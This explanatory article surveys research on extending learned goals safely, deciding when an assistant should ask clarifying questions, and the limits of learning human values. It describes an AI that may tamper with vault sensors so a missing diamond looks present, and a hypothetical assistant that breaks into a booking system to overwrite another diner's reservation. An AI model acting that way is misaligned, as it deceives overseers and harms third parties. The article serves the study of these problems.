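ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Stuart Armstrong, one of its developers, defines *concept extrapolation* in *concept extrapolation key posts* as taking a concept or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. Concept extrapolation is meant to deal with *model splintering*, his term in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) for when the concepts behind a model break down in new conditions.

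In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues tried ACE on the game whose agents ran past the coin to the right-hand end. An agent explored 50 levels with coins in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE then produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right. A person only needs to choose between two pictures, one for each candidate. After more training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without any human choice, got it in 65.4%.

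The improvement is encouraging, but it comes from one simple game in which a picture makes the right answer obvious. The algorithm was also proprietary, although Daniels and colleagues have since published a description of the version that classifies images and text.

They also applied ACE to a case where a measurement could replace the outcome it reports. Sensors report whether a diamond is still in a vault, but an AI system may have tampered with them. In the trusted training examples, "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report a diamond" always agree. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so the right head is the one that answers "no" when the two differ, and nobody has to choose between them. The best existing method ranked a real success above a fake one 98.5% of the time. ACE came within about a percentage point of that without using any sensor readings from the untrusted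 cases.

### Asking the user

An assistant that keeps interrupting people is a nuisance, so it needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete the old client list, and there are two lists. The assistant thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the user means the 2023 list. Deleting the right list has a value of 10, and deleting the wrong one has a value of −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so doing nothing, at 0, is better. Asking is better still if the interruption subtracts 1 and the answer always leads the assistant to delete the right list, because the value is then 10 − 1 = 9.

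| Probability of the likelier reading | Loss if wrong | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | −2 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 9.4 | 9 |

An assistant that is 95% sure should ask if the penalty for a mistake is 50 and act if it is 2. Under a rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure", it would wrongly act in the first case. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed thresholds of this kind and have agents compare the expected gain from a question with the effort of answering it. A person or the model still has to estimate how bad a mistake would be.

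#### Whether language models ask well

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five AI coding agent setups on vague instructions for running computer systems. Across 69 kinds of task, it varied how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified what to change, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents mostly acted on the wrong thing when the instruction left the object unclear. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour, although in the calculation above, whether an agent should ask can depend on the size of the loss.

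Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. So they trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct final answer. They used a separate reward to teach the model when to ask.

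How often a model asks for clarification is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. A model that always asked would catch every vague instruction, but it would also bother every user whose instructions were complete. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they judged correctly.

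A model can also ask good questions without asking many. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about programming tasks matched the 36.8% score of OpenAI's GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Its training favored questions that were relevant to the task and that a typical user could answer. The researchers found that extra questions could add irrelevant information that offset their benefit. Results may not carry over between products, though. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents on 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information, and found that changing the software that supplies a model with context and tools could help one model and hinder another.

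Several of these experiments used simulated users. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays the user and has a written statement of what the user meant. In *LHAW* (2026), the tool that answers an agent's questions has access to the original, complete instructions. Such tests measure how well an agent recovers an intention that somebody has already written down. Real users may be undecided or give misleading answers.

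### When the right reading is missing

All three approaches choose from a set of possible targets, which may not include the true one. The charity wants to keep its longest route short. A system that considers only weighted sums of the three route lengths can't represent this aim, because no fixed set of weights always picks out the longest route. More evidence would only make the system more confident in the wrong target that fits best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of a similar problem for a robot that sees terrain only as colour values, since there may be no weighted sum of those values that comes close to what Alice wants.

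Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from the obvious remedy of using more than two heads. They also point out that a person's labels can't recover an interpretation that no head has learned.

The labels can at least help reveal when neither head has found the right reading. With two heads and a yes-or-no question, exactly one head is right whenever they disagree. If one head matches the person on all 16 photographs, it has probably found the right reading. If one matches on 9 and the other on 7, the person probably has something else in mind. This check misses any mistake the heads share, because the person labels only photographs on which the heads disagree. Lee and colleagues consider random photographs a less efficient way to choose a head, but including a few would help expose shared mistakes.

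Language models may also suggest readings of an objective that nobody listed. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a robot sent to clean a room containing an elaborate house of cards. About a decade earlier, she worried that no robot would realise the owner wanted to keep it. Now she expects a language model to say so if asked. But developers have no reliable way to make a system optimise for what the model knows people want. In one of her examples, a model that had to explain its answer rejected making people merely think they were happy, but it approved when it had to answer only yes or no.

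### When the model of the person is wrong

To infer an aim from what someone wrote or said, a system needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. In the grass example, β = 1 made the robot 86% confident that Alice dislikes grass. With β = 5 it would be over 99.9% confident, and with β = 0.1 only 54%. Alice's single reward doesn't show which β is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats designers' errors as simple and random, and propose studying people to learn about systematic errors.

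People also judge by what they can see. Dragan imagines asking an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with hers. She sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which rewards behaviour she would have condemned if she had known.

Even a well-informed person can answer based on a proxy. An organiser comparing two delivery plans may choose the one with the smaller total at the bottom of the page. A system that accepts that answer without question would learn the error it was supposed to correct.

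An assistant can allow for unreliable answers. If users identify the right client list only nine times in ten, an assistant that always follows the answer can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3, instead of the 9 it could expect if users were always right. It does better to weigh the answer against what it already believed. If the user names the 2023 list, which was already the likelier one, that list is 97% likely to be right, and the assistant should delete it. If the user names the other list, the probability is only 69%, and the assistant should delete nothing until it knows more. Even if it never learns more, this policy has an expected value of 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 − 1 = 5.2.

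Repeating the question would help with careless mistakes, but an organiser who judges plans by total distance will probably give the same answer again. The assistant could instead ask about consequences, such as whether saving 20 km is worth somebody getting a cold dinner, which is more likely to work.

### Values about things people cannot observe

People care about some things they never see. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that tries to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One of two worlds has a genocide in a country he seldom hears about. Unless the system already treats the genocide as important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it and will rank the two worlds about equally, even though he would much prefer the one without it.

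Wentworth's explanation is that human values depend on *latent variables*, things people include in their picture of the world but have to infer, such as whether a stranger is in pain. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, a system that relies only on people's rankings will optimise their estimates of their values and ignore suffering they can't see. Learning from behaviour has a similar limit. De Font-Reaulx observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest from a small sample.

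The system could learn exactly how people judge and use its superior knowledge to inform them, for example by mentioning the genocide before asking for a ranking. This helps with facts that the system recognises as relevant. But *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* warns that even a perfect model of human judgement would leave a problem. A wide search for the options that people would rate highest finds options that look good to them but may not be good.

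It would be better to find the part of the system's model that corresponds to what people care about, such as the stranger's pain, and optimise that directly. But there may be no such part, because people can care about things that don't exist. A doctor in 1700 might have wanted to restore the balance of a patient's humours, the four fluids that were supposed to govern health. The model of a system with modern medical knowledge has no part that corresponds to that balance, however accurately the system models the doctor.

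Armstrong proposes extending the old concept to the new picture, though he accepts that a concept may not make much sense in extreme cases, such as defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. The extension is fairly easy if the doctor wanted balanced humours because he wanted the patient to live, since the system can then treat the infection. If the doctor valued the balance for its own sake, the system has no deeper goal to recover, and he would have to decide what to want instead.
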